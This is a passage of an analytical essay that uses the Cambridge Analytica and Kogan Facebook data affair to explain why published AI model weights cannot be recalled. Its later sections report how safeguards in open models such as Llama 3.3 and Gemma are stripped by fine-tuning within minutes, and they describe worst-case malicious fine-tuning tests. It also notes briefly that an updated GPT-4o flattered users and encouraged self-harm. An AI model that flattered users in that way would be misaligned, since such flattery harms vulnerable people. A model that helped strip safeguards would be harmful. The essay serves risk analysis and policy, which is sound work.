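In 2016, Facebook employees also circulated a video in which Cambridge Analytica's chief executive promoted the firm's ability to target voters by personality. From August to November, some members of the political advertising team knew that the firm was naming its Facebook and Instagram audiences after personality traits. The SEC treats these as red flags. They gave Facebook good reason to ask whether Cambridge Analytica still had Kogan's data, though they did not prove that it did, since the firm could have built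 such audiences in other ways.

### Kogan's defence

Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that others had "mined" the platform "left and right", and that he was the unlucky one whose work became linked to the Trump campaign. He is largely right about the collection of friends' data, which he called "a core feature" of the system, because thousands of other apps collected it too.

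His defence of the sale is weaker. When a committee member asked whether he had broken Facebook's terms, he said no, because "you cannot break something that is not really your policy", but he agreed that his actions were inconsistent with their wording. His best evidence is that, for at least a year and a half, his app's terms had claimed a right to sell the data. Facebook linked to those terms from its own login page, and nobody at the company objected until the Guardian's report.

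This is good evidence that Facebook did not check, but poor evidence that selling data was normal. Kogan pointed to thousands of others who collected data, but did not show that they sold it. He said he first noticed the conflict with Facebook's policy in March 2015, after consulting a lawyer. He made his last delivery to Cambridge Analytica in May, so he cannot claim ignorance for that one. He said the lawyer had advised him that Facebook's terms for users and for developers were inconsistent, and that Facebook could not defend the policy as its own.

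Others at Cambridge applied stricter standards. Stillwell had turned down the same buyer because of what he had told his users. The university's ethics committee rejected a proposal from Kogan in 2015, writing that Facebook's approach to consent "falls far below the ethical expectations of the university" (correspondence quoted in Research Live's *Researcher in Facebook scandal questioned in parliament*). Kogan himself told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that selling his laboratory's data would have been "a very serious breach of ethics", because its participants had agreed only to academic research. By that standard, a sale is acceptable if the participants have agreed to it, but the friends, who made up nearly all of the 30 million people, had not agreed to anything.

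Still, someone who misuses a published AI model could use the same defence about its licence, particularly if the developer has never enforced it.

### What Facebook told investors, reporters and users

More than 30 Facebook employees learned that Kogan had broken the Platform Policy, according to the SEC. They included senior managers in communications, legal, operations, policy and privacy. Yet on 28 January 2016, a few weeks after Kogan's confirmation, Facebook filed an annual report that described misuse of user data as something that "could" happen. It used similar wording in two more annual reports and six quarterly ones.

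The SEC blames this mainly on poor procedures. Facebook held quarterly meetings to identify events it might need to disclose. Several attendees knew about Kogan, but nobody raised the matter. The employees who monitored policy violations never saw the draft warnings about data misuse, and Facebook did not tell its outside auditors or lawyers what had happened. If the SEC is right, the people who wrote the warnings may not have known the warnings were misleading.

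Ignorance is harder to accept as an excuse for what Facebook told reporters, because its communications group did know. In February 2017 the group began referring reporters to a statement in which Cambridge Analytica denied using Facebook data. In March it told them, "Our investigation to date has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing." The Intercept published that statement on 30 March 2017, more than a year after Facebook had concluded that Kogan broke its rules.

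According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), an appeals court ruled in a shareholder suit in 2023 that, on the facts alleged, the risk warnings in Facebook's filings directly contradicted what the company knew. But it upheld the dismissal of the claim about the press statement because the shareholders had not alleged enough to suggest an intent to deceive. In particular, they had not adequately alleged that Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica was still using data it had certified as deleted. The rest of the suit continues, and in August 2026 the shareholders asked the court to let them sue as a class (MLex's *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation* (2026)).

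Facebook settled with the SEC for $100 million, about sixteen hours of its 2018 revenue. It did so "without admitting or denying" the allegations, according to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019).

Facebook publicly confirmed the transfer on Friday 16 March 2018, after the stock market had closed. The New York Times and the Guardian had told the company that they were about to publish, and it published its statement first. Grewal (2018), in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, acknowledged that the company had learned of the violation in 2015. The next morning he added that it was "completely false" to call this a data breach, because "everyone involved gave their consent". At most, this was true of the people who had installed the app. On Monday Facebook's shares fell by nearly 7%, though by then investors were also reacting to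 the newspapers' stories.

Users therefore waited two years and three months for Facebook to confirm what it had known since December 2015. Guardian readers could have learned of the allegation that month, but not whether it was true or whether their own data was involved. An earlier announcement would have let users know during the 2016 election that a political consultancy had bought data on about 30 million of them, though it would not have brought the data back.

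Facebook chose this delay, and losing control of the data did not cause it. A developer who learns that someone has misused its published weights can disclose the misuse the same day.

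## Why Facebook could not recover the data

Kogan and Cambridge Analytica could have returned the data and still kept copies, so Facebook needed every copy destroyed. It removed Kogan's app, demanded that the data be deleted and collected written assurances that it had been. Facebook did not try to inspect anyone's computers until March 2018, when newspapers reported that copies had survived.

### Removing the app

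Facebook could remove the app without anybody's cooperation because every request for data went through its servers. But by December 2015, removing it could prevent little, because existing apps had lost friend permissions in April and Kogan had made his last delivery in May.

Facebook had missed a better opportunity the year before. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the affair and told Parliament in an October 2020 letter that Kogan had applied on 6 May 2014 to keep his app's extended permissions after the grace year, for research (ICO, 2020). Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms, but it let the app keep its existing access for the rest of the year. Kogan signed his agreement with SCL Elections four weeks after he applied.

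The refusal gave Facebook no reason to suspect a sale, because nobody had agreed to one yet. Still, removing the app in May 2014 would have prevented nearly all of the harm, since a new app could not have used friend permissions.

### What a signed assurance is worth

A certification of deletion is a signed statement by a recipient that it has destroyed the data. It has some value, because a false one can expose the signer to a lawsuit and a careful firm may search its computers more thoroughly before signing. But a firm can sign one and still keep a copy, and Facebook cannot tell from the document alone whether it has.

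A firm's signed certification that it has deleted data can be weak evidence, and most of its value comes from the chance that somebody will check it. Suppose Facebook thought there was a 50% chance that Cambridge Analytica had deleted everything, and that a firm that had done so would certainly sign. If a firm that had kept a copy would sign with probability *q*, the chance that a firm that signs has really deleted the data is 1/(1 + *q*). With *q* at 0.9, a signature raises Facebook's confidence from 50% to only 53%. If fear of an inspection reduced *q* to 0.2, a signature would raise it to 83%.

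By June 2016 Facebook also knew that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had left the underlying data out of their first answers, and it responded by asking for more assurances. In August its lawyers wrote to Cambridge Analytica contractors that the data "must be deleted immediately", according to The New Daily's *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018), a reprint of the New York Times investigation. The Press and Journal reported that Facebook also signed confidential agreements requiring Kogan and Christopher Wylie, the former SCL employee, to delete the data, and that it later released those agreements.

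The assurances may even have discouraged Facebook from checking. In a statement quoted by Bailiwick Express, Facebook later said that it had followed up other press reports about Cambridge Analytica, but that "this led us back to their legal certification from January 2016". Facebook accepted the certification as an answer to the reports, when they were a reason to test it. *Facebook agrees to pay £500,000 fine over Cambridge Analytica scandal*, in The Independent, reports that the ICO concluded Facebook had not done enough to make sure that those holding the data deleted it.

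### The evidence that copies survived

In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica still had most or all of the data. Its reporters had seen a set of raw profile data, and a former employee told them he had recently seen hundreds of gigabytes unencrypted on the company's servers. Later that month Channel 4 News' *Revealed* (2018) described a 2014 file with personality profiles of 136,000 people in Colorado. People had passed such data around through ordinary email accounts outside the company's systems. Channel 4's reporters showed residents of Arvada, a Colorado suburb, that they were in the file.

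These reports prove that copies existed somewhere, but they are weaker evidence that Cambridge Analytica itself had kept one, because only the former employee's account places the data on its servers. The company told Channel 4 News that former staff had stolen data in 2014 and had each signed an undertaking that they had since deleted it. If the Colorado file came from them, that clears Cambridge Analytica on this point, but it also means that another set of signed promises had failed to get the data deleted.

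Facebook now tried to check, announcing on 19 March that it had hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, and that Cambridge Analytica had agreed to give the firm complete access to its servers. Kogan had agreed verbally to an audit and Wylie had so far declined, according to Facebook's *Pursuing Forensic Audits to Investigate Cambridge Analytica Claims* (2018). The auditors were in Cambridge Analytica's London office that evening but left when the ICO, which was seeking a warrant to search the office, asked them to stop. Damian Collins, who chaired the UK committee, said that "the proper authorities" should investigate (Fortune (2018)).

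He had a point, since Facebook was itself under suspicion and had an interest in what the auditors found. But the halt left Facebook unable to check what data Cambridge Analytica held. In April its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, admitted that "we don't know exactly what they have", as Fortune (2018) reported in a later article. In October Facebook told the US Senate's intelligence committee that the ICO still had the only known copy of Cambridge Analytica's systems and would have to release it before an audit could begin (Facebook's *Questions for the Record* (2018)).

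The best evidence therefore comes from the ICO, whose investigators reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. From emails and interviews with former employees, they worked out that staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted what they found. In April 2017, around the time that chief executive Alexander Nix signed a certificate for Facebook, staff ran scripts that deleted backup files, data stored with Amazon's cloud service, and a database called "kogan_import".

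Cambridge Analytica's assurance of January 2016 was wrong, and some of the data remained on its systems through the 2016 election. The company may not have been lying, because even an honest executive could not have known that a certificate of deletion was true. The ICO describes careless record-keeping, staff who switched between several email accounts, and messages in which staff tried to work out whether they had deleted the data.

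Nix certified in April 2017 that the company had destroyed the data in "both active and redundant storage", but it is unclear whether it had. The ICO found that staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked. It also found data that appeared to come from Kogan and Cambridge Analytica in several people's Gmail accounts and on servers, though it could not always confirm the source. Some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged.

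The ICO had search warrants and could prosecute, yet for the copies it did not hold, it did what Facebook had done and required the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies.

### Scores and models that outlast the data

Deleting page likes does not delete the data derived from them. If Cambridge Analytica had deleted all of Ben's likes, his extraversion score could still have been in a voter database, next to his name and address. If it had deleted the score too, it could still have kept the *b*s in the formula that produced it. Those numbers contain no record of Ben, but anyone who has them can score other people from their likes.

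Cambridge Analytica had mixed Kogan's data with its own. According to the ICO, the company matched people by name, birth date and location, and added Kogan's data to a larger database of voter files and consumer records. It then used machine learning to compute further scores, such as how partisan a person was, for everyone in the database. There was also evidence that it used similar models with data from the Republican National Committee. A keyword search would find a file with Kogan's name on it, but could easily miss a column of scores in a voter table or a model trained on them.

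Facebook had anticipated this and asked Cambridge Analytica to delete all data "derived from the Facebook platform". Cambridge Analytica's emailed confirmation in January 2016 was clearly narrower than the request. It said only that the company had deleted "the data we received from Dr Kogan", according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica 'Retained Facebook Data Derivatives'*, which summarises a report by The Observer.

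Former employees told The Observer that the models stayed in a "hidden corner" of a server until an internal audit in March 2017. Cambridge Analytica denied having a secret cache and said that its search for derived data, a "lengthy process" that began after the first deletion, ended in April 2017 (Engadget's *Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data models survived until 2017* (2018)). But Facebook said the firm's lawyers had stated in September 2016 that all the derived data was gone. That statement contradicts the company's later account, which the scripts of April 2017 support. The company had the models during the election, whether staff hid them or overlooked them.

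An anonymous former executive told The Observer that Facebook ignored the omission because Cambridge Analytica was spending millions of dollars on advertising there. He had an obvious reason to shift the blame, and a lack of interest would explain just as well why Facebook inspected nothing.

The surviving models may not have been very useful. The ICO thought their predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build them, and it found that some of the company's staff were sceptical of the models.

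### The order to delete the algorithms

In November 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data and anything that originated from it "in whole or in part", "including any algorithms or equations". The *Final Order* therefore covered the *b*s as well as the likes. It also required the company to name everyone with whom it had shared the data. Kogan and Nix had agreed to similar deletion requirements in settlements that July.

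As proof, the FTC asked for a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. This was stronger than Facebook's certification because a false statement would be a crime, but it was still a certification. The order also gave the FTC access to the company's computers and to documents about its role and assets. That access could help only with equipment the company still controlled, and the FTC noted that the corporate records covered by this provision did not include the data and models it had ordered destroyed.

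Hardly anyone was left to obey the FTC's order, either. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint. The order applied to the company, its successors, and officers, staff and others acting with it who knew of the order. It did not automatically cover everyone who had a copy of the data. Noah Phillips wrote in the accompanying *Opinion of the Commission* that "individuals or other entities still possess" the data or models based on it. Because nobody contested the case, the FTC could accept this as fact without testing it, but it fits what the ICO found.

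No one could therefore verify full compliance. The material the ICO held was a partial exception, because the ICO could oversee its destruction directly and did not have to rely on others' assurances. In October 2020 it reported that it had begun returning seized equipment to the administrators of Cambridge Analytica's parent group, and that its staff were ensuring the safe destruction of any data, models and derivatives.

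### The review of other apps

Kogan's app was one of many thousands that had collected friends' data. On 21 March 2018 Facebook promised to investigate every app that had obtained large amounts of user data before the 2014 restrictions. By May it had looked at thousands of apps and suspended about 200, and by August it had suspended more than 400. In September 2019 it announced that the investigation had covered millions of apps, and that it had suspended tens of thousands, belonging to about 400 developers.

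Court documents unsealed in Massachusetts that month put the number of suspended apps at 69,000. Facebook had suspended most of them because their developers did not cooperate with the investigation, and had flagged about 10,000 for possible misuse of data. Not all of these apps had misused data, and Facebook pointed out that many were still being tested and had never gone live. But Facebook could learn little from the many developers who ignored its questions. Suspension threatens only developers who still need Facebook, so it gave the company no leverage over someone who had abandoned an app in 2013 and kept the database.

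Facebook also had no realistic way to inspect the computers of developers in Russia or in China, which had blocked Facebook since 2009. In a February 2023 letter to Zuckerberg, the US senators Mark Warner and Marco Rubio said internal documents unsealed in a privacy lawsuit showed that nearly 90,000 developers in China and more than 42,000 in Russia had been able to obtain user data. This access is not evidence that the developers misused data.

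Even a developer with good intentions could lose control of the data. David Stillwell, who had refused to sell the myPersonality data to Cambridge Analytica, shared it with other researchers for academic work. More than 280 people at nearly 150 institutions had access. In May 2018 New Scientist reported that students had posted a working username and password with some code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and that the login had been online for about four years. The names had been removed from the records, but they were detailed enough that someone might have identified people from them. It is unclear who used the password.

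That August, Facebook banned myPersonality, an app active mainly before 2012, because its owners had refused an audit and had shared data with only limited protection. Facebook said it would notify about 4 million people. Stillwell had set conditions on who could have the data, which controlled access better than Facebook's rules had with Kogan, but the data still leaked through someone two steps removed from him.

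### What would have worked

An early audit would probably have found a good deal. The "kogan_import" database still existed in April 2017, so a competent inspector could have found it in January 2016. Cambridge Analytica might have refused an audit, but in 2018 it agreed to one within days, and Facebook could have threatened to ban the firm, whose business depended partly on advertising there. Inspecting the company's servers would still have missed the copies in private email accounts and those held by Kogan's other customers, and no inspection could have shown that every copy was gone.

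Larger contractual penalties might have deterred the sale, but only if Facebook had a fair chance of discovering it. Kogan's company received £200,000 for its second delivery. If Facebook discovered one such sale in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed £20 million for such sales to lose money on average. A company as new as Kogan's could hardly have paid that much.

Facebook could more easily have limited what developers copied. Ending friend permissions sooner, for instance, would not have depended on anybody's honesty.

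Facebook could also have answered researchers' questions without giving them the raw data. It had already done this with Kogan. Facebook says he could see only anonymised totals for the ten or so papers he wrote with its staff. Nobody has suggested that Cambridge Analytica obtained anything useful from those totals. Kogan had access to Facebook data in both ways, and the scandal came from the one that gave him a copy of individual profiles.

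Such a system could still reveal data about individuals. If Kogan could ask how many people in a group of 101 liked a page, and then ask about the same group without Ben, he could compare the two answers to learn whether Ben liked it. To prevent this, Facebook would have had to limit the questions or make the answers less precise. It would also have had to refuse some uses altogether. Pandora, for example, needed to know what a particular listener's friends liked, which it could not learn from totals.

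After developers had copied users' data, Facebook still controlled one of the main places where the data was useful. Digiday noted that an advertiser with people's names, birthdays and genders could upload them to Facebook and target ads at those people. Facebook could ban an advertiser it knew had misused data, as it did with Cambridge Analytica in March 2018. It could also have given the affected users new Facebook IDs so that the old ones no longer led to their profiles, although the names and birthdays would still have been usable. By contrast, someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them without using any service the developer controls.

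## Why published model weights cannot be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people used through the company's servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the two models to show what recall means. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but the copies people already had would have kept working.

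### From upload to offline use

A developer publishes a model by uploading files that consist mostly of long lists of numbers. Anyone who downloads the files has a copy as good as the original and can upload it elsewhere.

The files are large. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 GB. Users often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte each, the same model takes up 50 GB and works slightly worse. Even when compressed, some models are too big for an ordinary computer. The German news site KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, at 217 GB (KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026)).

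This limits who can misuse the biggest models directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, expects the risk to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. But it also points out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, after which everyone else only has to download it. Someone without a suitable computer can rent one.

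Downstream users also change the weights. Fine-tuning shifts many of them slightly. Merging combines two models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging their weights, so that a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3. People can then compress, fine-tune or merge the result again. A platform that searched for exact copies of the original files would miss all of these modified versions.

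Researchers have better methods than searching for exact copies. According to Casper and colleagues, statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently, and other methods can reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. These methods require the suspect model's weights, so they can help trace models on public platforms but can't find one on a private computer. The ICO had the same difficulty with Kogan's data, since it could find "kogan_import" only on systems it could examine.

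In the last step, someone runs the model. Questions to a downloaded model need never leave the user's own machine, which can be offline.

### Takedowns, licences and corrected versions

A developer that regrets a release can delete the files from its own page and ask platforms to remove other copies. This makes the model harder for casual users to find, and may do a lot to limit its spread if hardly anyone has downloaded it yet. But people who have downloaded the model keep their copies, and a single copy is enough for it to start spreading again. Meta's first LLaMA model spread quickly in 2023 after it leaked beyond the researchers Meta had approved.

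Whether a recall succeeds depends more on how many people hold copies than on how honest they are. If *n* people have a copy, and each independently deletes it with probability *d*, the chance that every copy is deleted is *d*^*n*. Five parties held data from Kogan's app, counting his own company. If each had been 90% likely to delete everything, the chance of complete deletion would have been 59%. With 10,000 holders who are each 99.9% likely to delete a model, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. Real holders do not decide independently, but no plausible adjustment for this makes recall likely for a popular model.

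A developer can also terminate the licence. Hospitals and most companies that run open models for paying customers would probably comply, because they are easy to identify, have legal advice and have something to lose, but a fraudster would ignore the termination. Some users may not even know the terms, since Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to the modified versions people upload.

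Publishing a corrected version of the weights helps users who suffer from a fault, if they hear about it and install the new files, but anyone who benefits from the fault will keep the old ones. Suppose a model turns out to write unusually convincing phishing emails. The developer of a hosted model can fix this for every customer on the same day, but scammers who have downloaded open weights will keep using the old version.

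Some users want open weights because they cannot be recalled. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts it as a benefit that providers cannot change or withdraw a model that others depend on. A laboratory that tested a model last year can still run the same one, whatever has happened to the company that made it. If providers could reliably recall weights, the laboratory could lose access along with fraudsters.

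### Why Facebook's platform was easier to shut

Facebook hosted access to its data through the Graph API, so on 30 April 2015 it could stop nearly all apps from collecting more data about users' friends. It lost control only of the data developers had already copied. A developer who had never asked for Ben's birthday could no longer get it, and one who had collected his likes in 2014 did not receive the pages he liked in 2016.

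Anyone who downloads open weights gets everything the model can do at once, so the developer has no later requests to refuse. Facebook would have been in the same position if it had published its whole user database as a file.

Kogan's data also reached relatively few people, most of them identifiable, so the ICO had specific people to approach. Because Facebook's rules forbade the sale of the data, those people had reason to be discreet, which kept the number of copies down. People who hold open weights, by contrast, are usually allowed to share them and do so openly.

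Old copies of model weights are less useful to a person with a laptop than old copies of Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica's servers reportedly held hundreds of gigabytes of profile data, about as much as the files of a large model. Searching a database of names and birthdays doesn't require special hardware, but running a model of that size does. This requirement doesn't help anyone recall the weights, which are clearly harder to recall than the profile data.

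The better match for Facebook's platform, in how access worked, is a hosted AI model whose customers save its answers.

| | Graph API before 2015 | Hosted AI model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | Stored facts, request by request | Answers, request by request | The whole model at once |
| What the owner can see | Every request | Every question and answer | At most, the download |
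| What the owner can stop | Later requests | Later requests | Downloads from its own page |
| What the recipient keeps | Facts already collected | Answers already collected | A working model |

A developer can use saved answers to train another model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the US company Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its own model, Inkling. The same kind of training would work with answers from a closed, hosted model. If the host then closed the customer's account, the customer would still have the answers and the new model. Similarly, Kogan's personality scores still existed after his access to Facebook ended.

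A hosted AI model leaks more slowly than Facebook's user data did. An app that asked for a user's birthday got an exact copy. Each answer from an AI model reveals only a little about the model, so an imitator needs many answers and still ends up with an approximation. The host can also notice an account that sends far more queries than a normal customer would. Facebook found similar warning signs in its 2013 audit of its apps, but a company that sees a warning sign may not act on it.

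### Removing the safeguards

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested the safeguards in open-weight models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the FT's article, says the FT removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using freely available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also answered questions that its original had refused, including some about chemical attacks and credit card theft.

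The creator of the software told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and many of the downloads may have come from curious people who meant no harm. In the FT's tests the models answered, which leaves little doubt that the safeguards had been removed but does not show that a criminal could have used the answers. Google did not dispute the result, and called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

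A little more training can remove a model's safeguards, because teaching a model to refuse leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

Researchers have tried to make refusal harder to undo. They usually measure success by how many steps of fine-tuning a defence withstands, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps. Even an honest developer's tests of its own safeguards therefore deserve some suspicion, because people are bad at imagining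 attacks on their own work.

Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A company that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions about parcels might not think to check for this.

### Staged access before release

Developers lose most of their influence over a model once they publish its weights, so they have to take precautions before the upload. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous in an open model than in a hosted one, because nothing will later block users' access to it.

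One precaution is to host a model before publishing its weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings before Z.AI opened API access. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, later than it had announced. According to KIberblick, the model card lists a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24.4 for the previous version.

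The delay gave some defenders a head start of about two weeks and gave Z.AI time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but it did not remove the ability. A trial period is probably most useful for faults that ordinary use exposes quickly, as happened with GPT-4o, and less useful for finding out what people will do once they can change the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss a partial remedy, in which the developer lets outsiders fine-tune the hosted model. They suggest that a developer using this as a trial would want to leave the training data unrestricted, to see realistic misuse while it can still change its plans.

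Facebook did things in the opposite order, opening friend permissions to every developer years before it began to review apps.

### Testing a deliberately worsened model

Before releasing a model, a developer can also fine-tune it as a malicious user might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss to make it as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They gave the biology version a web browser and trained the hacking version on security contests. Both versions did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was already available and that the company rated below its "High" level of risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what was possible in biology.

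These results contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI did not release the worsened versions, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)).

This is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting the refusals. OpenAI also had better training tools than almost any attacker, so its failure to reach the "High" level is real evidence. But the company was judging its own product, and it could only use the methods available in August 2025. As methods improve, people will be able to get more out of the same gpt-oss weights.

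The practice was also rare. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Facebook could have estimated with little effort how many people's data a dishonest developer could collect with a quiz. Parakilas's list of bad actors was a start, but nobody seems to have made that estimate.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

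If a model never learns something, nobody can uncover it by removing a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them.
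2. A small AI model read the remaining documents and discarded those that it judged to be about dangerous biology.

More than 90% of documents never reached the second stage, so the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the list had caught. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material. The protection lasted through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), enough to fill roughly 2,000 books. That is more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand.

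This is the most encouraging result on open-weight safety so far, but it has several limits. The models were small, and the researchers mostly tested the models' knowledge with biology questions, not realistic tasks. A filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, for instance through a web search. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Running 10,000 steps may also be quick and inexpensive. Casper and colleagues, including the researchers who led *Deep Ignorance*, note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may find it harder to collect the 2,000 books than to run the training, though how much harder is unknown.

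Filtering also seems to work better when researchers remove a whole field of science than when they target narrower topics or general behaviour such as rudeness. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, and its own researchers found that this made little difference. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the FT that a model trained without material on dangerous subjects may fail to detect when someone is using it for a dangerous purpose.

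Hacking is an especially difficult case because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. Moonshot published unusually clear figures on this in October 2026. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding work.

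Moonshot then compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. On Moonshot's own test, in which the model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

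The share of tasks that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the 57 points that the new training would otherwise have added to the score. One likely reason is that hacking and programming are hard to separate. Another is that Moonshot started filtering late. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept what K3 had learned about security in its first and longest stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the beginning.

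AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not promise a harmless model. Judged by that aim, the cuts may have mattered more than one would expect from a difference of 9.5 points. K3.1 Pro came out slightly behind V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, but would have beaten it without the cuts. Moonshot puts V4.1-Flash's score at 85.7%.

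These experiments bear on Shevlane's claim that a model's owner cannot share part of it and withhold the rest. Filtering comes close to doing that for biology, but Shevlane still seems mostly right about hacking.

### Weights that a developer could switch off

Some researchers would like to release a model in a form that still depends on its developer. The developer could keep a few layers on its own servers, so that the user's part is useless without them. It could also tie the model to approved hardware, or encrypt it so that it runs only with the developer's cooperation. Any of these would make recall possible in principle.

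None of these methods is ready for the largest models. Splitting a model slows it down, because the two parts must exchange messages for each piece of text they produce, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct a small missing part. The encryption methods that Casper and colleagues review can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion. They also say, reasonably, that a model released this way would not be open-weight in the usual sense. Users could no longer run it independently, which is a large part of why they want the weights.

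A less drastic idea is to train a model so that its dangerous abilities sit in a separate part, which the developer leaves out of the release. Thinking Machines lists separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as a research aim in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

### Do old releases stop mattering?

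One reply is that a permanent release need not be a permanent danger, because better models replace older ones. Nobody planning a cyberattack today would choose Kimi K3 over K3.1 Pro. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of leading open ones, and AISI puts the lead in hacking at four to seven months (Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)). If these estimates are right, the risk added by a particular release may last only until somebody publishes a better model.

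People can change their passwords, but not personal data such as their birthdays. A thief can use a copy of that data made in 2014 to impersonate someone just as well in 2034.

Some of Kogan's data, however, goes out of date. People move house, and the pages Ben liked in 2014 become a poorer guide to him every year. Personality scores made from those likes would be a poor basis for an election campaign now, and may never have been a good one. The data has probably kept most of its value to an identity thief, even though it has probably lost most of what made it useful to Cambridge Analytica.

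Whether a model becomes less dangerous with age depends on how people misuse it. The argument that it does is strongest for hacking, since software companies repair flaws and can use newer models to find them first. Even then, an old model remains dangerous to anyone who doesn't install the repairs. The argument is weaker for biology, because no update can protect people from a known pathogen the way one protects a computer. And some kinds of misuse never needed an advanced model. An image generator that can make a fake nude picture of a real person can still do so for as long as someone keeps the file.

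People can also get more out of the same published weights over time, as they learn to fine-tune the model more effectively, let it reason for longer, or connect it to new tools. Casper and colleagues point out that such changes can make a model much more capable than its developer advertised, and that nobody understands very well how much open models can improve this way. Ben's birthday can't improve like this, although a thief can make more use of it by combining it with data from other leaks.

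The more serious problem is that old models become obsolete because more capable ones are released. K3 matters less now because K3.1 Pro is available and solves more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks. The risk from K3 has shrunk only relative to the larger risk from K3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

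The reply also assumes that developers will keep releasing open models. If they one day agree that their next models are too dangerous to publish, anyone who wants a model without safeguards or supervision will have nothing better than the last open one. That model might remain the best available choice for years, and its developer would still be unable to recall it.

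## Meta's releases of model weights from 2023 to 2026

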